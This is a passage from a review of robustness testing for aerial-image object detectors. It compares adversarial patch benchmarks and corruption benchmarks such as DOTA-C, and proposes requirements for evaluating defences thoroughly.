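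Lian and colleagues benchmarked patch attacks on aircraft detection in aerial images. They trained ten detectors on DOTA, used RSOD images to compute patches against each one, and tested every patch on all ten. They did this both with patches on the aircraft and with patches beside them. The table gives each detector's AP under patches computed against that same detector, scaled so that its AP on clean images is 100.

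| Detector | Random patch on aircraft | Optimised patch on aircraft | Optimised patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7 | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

The random patch is a valuable control. The paper's headline drop of 87.86 points for YOLOv2 matches the gap between the random and optimised patches, so it excludes the effect of covering the aircraft. The paper does not test a random patch beside the aircraft, which would have shown how much any unfamiliar object nearby disturbs the detector.

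Testing every patch on every detector also reveals weak attacks. Patches computed on seven other detectors lowered YOLOv5n's score more than the patch computed on YOLOv5n itself, and the strongest lowered it to 75.4. The lowest score across all ten patches is therefore a better estimate of the worst case than the white-box score.

Rankings from digital tests may not hold for printed patches. In digital tests, patches beside the aircraft were more effective than patches on the aircraft against seven of the ten detectors, but the patches beside the aircraft lost most of their effect when printed.

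Mei and colleagues extended the benchmark to 20 detectors and four kinds of patch attack, and separately tested 23 scene classifiers. For both tests, they also added seven natural disturbances, including sensor noise, rain, snow and fog, to the images at five strengths.

Random noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced the detectors' performance the most. Rain, snow and fog reduced it less. Larger versions of a detector were usually more robust, although the second-largest YOLOv5 sometimes outperformed the largest.

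### Benchmarks of clouds and other natural damage

DOTA-C and DOTA-Cloudy, both from *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, contain no adversary. DOTA-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, at five strengths to the DOTA-v1.0 test images. DOTA-Cloudy adds real clouds, cut from ten scenes by the Landsat 8 satellite. The scores for DOTA-C are the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and its ratio to the clean score (rPC):

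$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{19\cdot 5}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP50}_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{\mathrm{AP50}_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where c is the kind of corruption and s its strength. RoI Transformer, for example, had an mPC of 39.9 and a clean AP50 of 76.1, which gives an rPC of 52.5%. This average covers very different cases, from 63.5 under changes in brightness to 14.7 under zoom blur.

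The rotation-equivariant ReDet did best of the eleven oriented detectors, with an rPC of 59.9%, while the other ten scored between 52% and 55%. Clouds lowered scores less, and detectors kept 79% to 86% of their clean scores. Replacing RoI Transformer's ResNet-50 backbone with a ConvNeXt-T of similar size raised its rPC to 63.8%, while a much larger ResNet-152 left it almost unchanged.

Scores from different corruption benchmarks are not comparable. In *REOBench*, the foundation model SatMAE kept 91% of its clean mAP on corrupted DIOR images, but *REOBench* uses different kinds and strengths of corruption from DOTA-C.

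### Whether natural and adversarial robustness go together

Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are measured differently, though a detector could do well on both. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) describes corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) excludes adversarial changes because of this difference.

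In Mei and colleagues' benchmark, YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 ranked in the top two under nearly every natural disturbance, but neither was in the top five against patches beside the aircraft or against printed backgrounds. The two were also the best detectors on clean images, and the ranking under natural disturbances uses plain mAP, so it partly repeats the clean ranking.

Six of the oriented detectors in DOTA-C also appear in the white-box experiments of *FFA*, the attack on backbone features. The table compares the share of clean AP50 that each detector kept.

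| Detector | Kept under corruption | Kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReDet | 59.9% | 23% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 54.6% | 11% |
| Rotated FCOS | 54.5% | 12% |
| S2A-Net | 53.8% | 6% |
| Oriented R-CNN | 53.7% | 4% |
| RoI Transformer | 52.5% | 21% |

The detectors rank in almost the same order in both columns, except for RoI Transformer. Its high score under attack may be misleading, because its score under a similar attack fell by more than half when the attacker followed more candidate boxes. But the agreement between the columns is weak evidence, because five of the detectors are within about two points of one another under corruption and the two experiments used different DOTA images.

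*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) has far more data, from 61 detectors of everyday objects. It found no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption, but a strong one between accuracy on clean images and robustness to corruption. It scores each detector's robustness to corruption by its result under the single worst corruption, and these scores were all very low, which leaves little room for any correlation to appear.

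When Chen and colleagues trained detectors on weak adversarial examples, accuracy improved under all 15 corruptions they tested, with the largest gain under random noise.

How much a defence appears to help depends on the metric. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, adding simulated weather to plain fine-tuning greatly raised average precision (AP) under the defence-aware patch but barely changed mean confidence. At a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.5, the weather training would have helped very little.

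Natural image degradation, such as bad weather, can also add to the effect of an attack. With random weather in the test images, the full *ARMOR* detector's mean confidence under the defence-aware patch fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Testing weather and attacks separately would miss their combined effect.

### A sound test

Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, call for more comprehensive ways to evaluate defences. The failures and disagreements described so far suggest the following requirements:

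- **Attack settings.** State the budget, the number of steps and the step size, and try several of each. RobustDet's protection disappeared under smaller steps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* puts the budget and the number of steps into the name of its score, which makes accidental comparisons less likely.
- **Losses and restarts.** Attack the class, box and objectness losses separately and together, each from several random starting points. For each image, keep the version that hides the most objects and, separately, the one that causes the most false alarms.
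- **Baselines.** Include an undefended detector, one with plain adversarial training and, for patches, an unoptimised pattern of the same size.
- **Breakdown.** Report results by object size and class. Where boxes are oriented, compute the IoU between the rotated boxes, at a threshold of 0.75 as well as 0.5.
- **Use in practice.** Report the share of objects found and the false alarms per square kilometre at a fixed cut-off.
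- **New places.** Test on scenes from other locations. If researchers divide the data after tiling, neighbouring tiles can put the same strip of ground into both the training and the test set.

The attack also has to pass through the whole system, including any cleaning step. For a large scene, the tester should compute one perturbation for the entire image, cut the image into tiles and add up the gradients wherever tiles overlap. After the last step, the tester merges the boxes, removes duplicates and only then calculates the scores.

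Attacking a whole Gaofen-2 scene of 1,200 tiles with 20 steps, five restarts and three losses takes 360,000 forward and backward passes. Attacking a block of four overlapping tiles, 1,848 pixels wide, takes only 1,200 and still tests the overlaps.

The next table compares five of the main studies with these requirements. Li and colleagues used everyday photographs and are included for comparison.

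| Study | Attack settings | Attacks | Baselines | Breakdown | False alarms | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAConv detector | no step size | four | undefended and earlier defences | by class on one dataset | within mAP | same datasets as training |
| *ARMOR* | several variations | roof patches, some ground patterns | undefended, plain fine-tuning, random patch | one class | within AP | mostly the training sites |
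| Lian and colleagues | fixed | two methods, two positions | random patch on aircraft only | one class | precision | different dataset |
| Mei and colleagues | fixed | four kinds of patch | no random patch in the printed test | one class | within AP | different dataset and scale models |
| Li and colleagues | complete, several step sizes | three losses | undefended, plain adversarial training | by size | error analysis | same datasets as training |

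None of the five gives the number of false alarms per square kilometre or attacks a large scene through tiling and duplicate removal. DOTA-C comes closest to testing the whole system, because it corrupts each scene before tiling and scores oriented boxes. Its code could be adapted into an adversarial version by replacing the random corruption with a perturbation computed across all the tiles.
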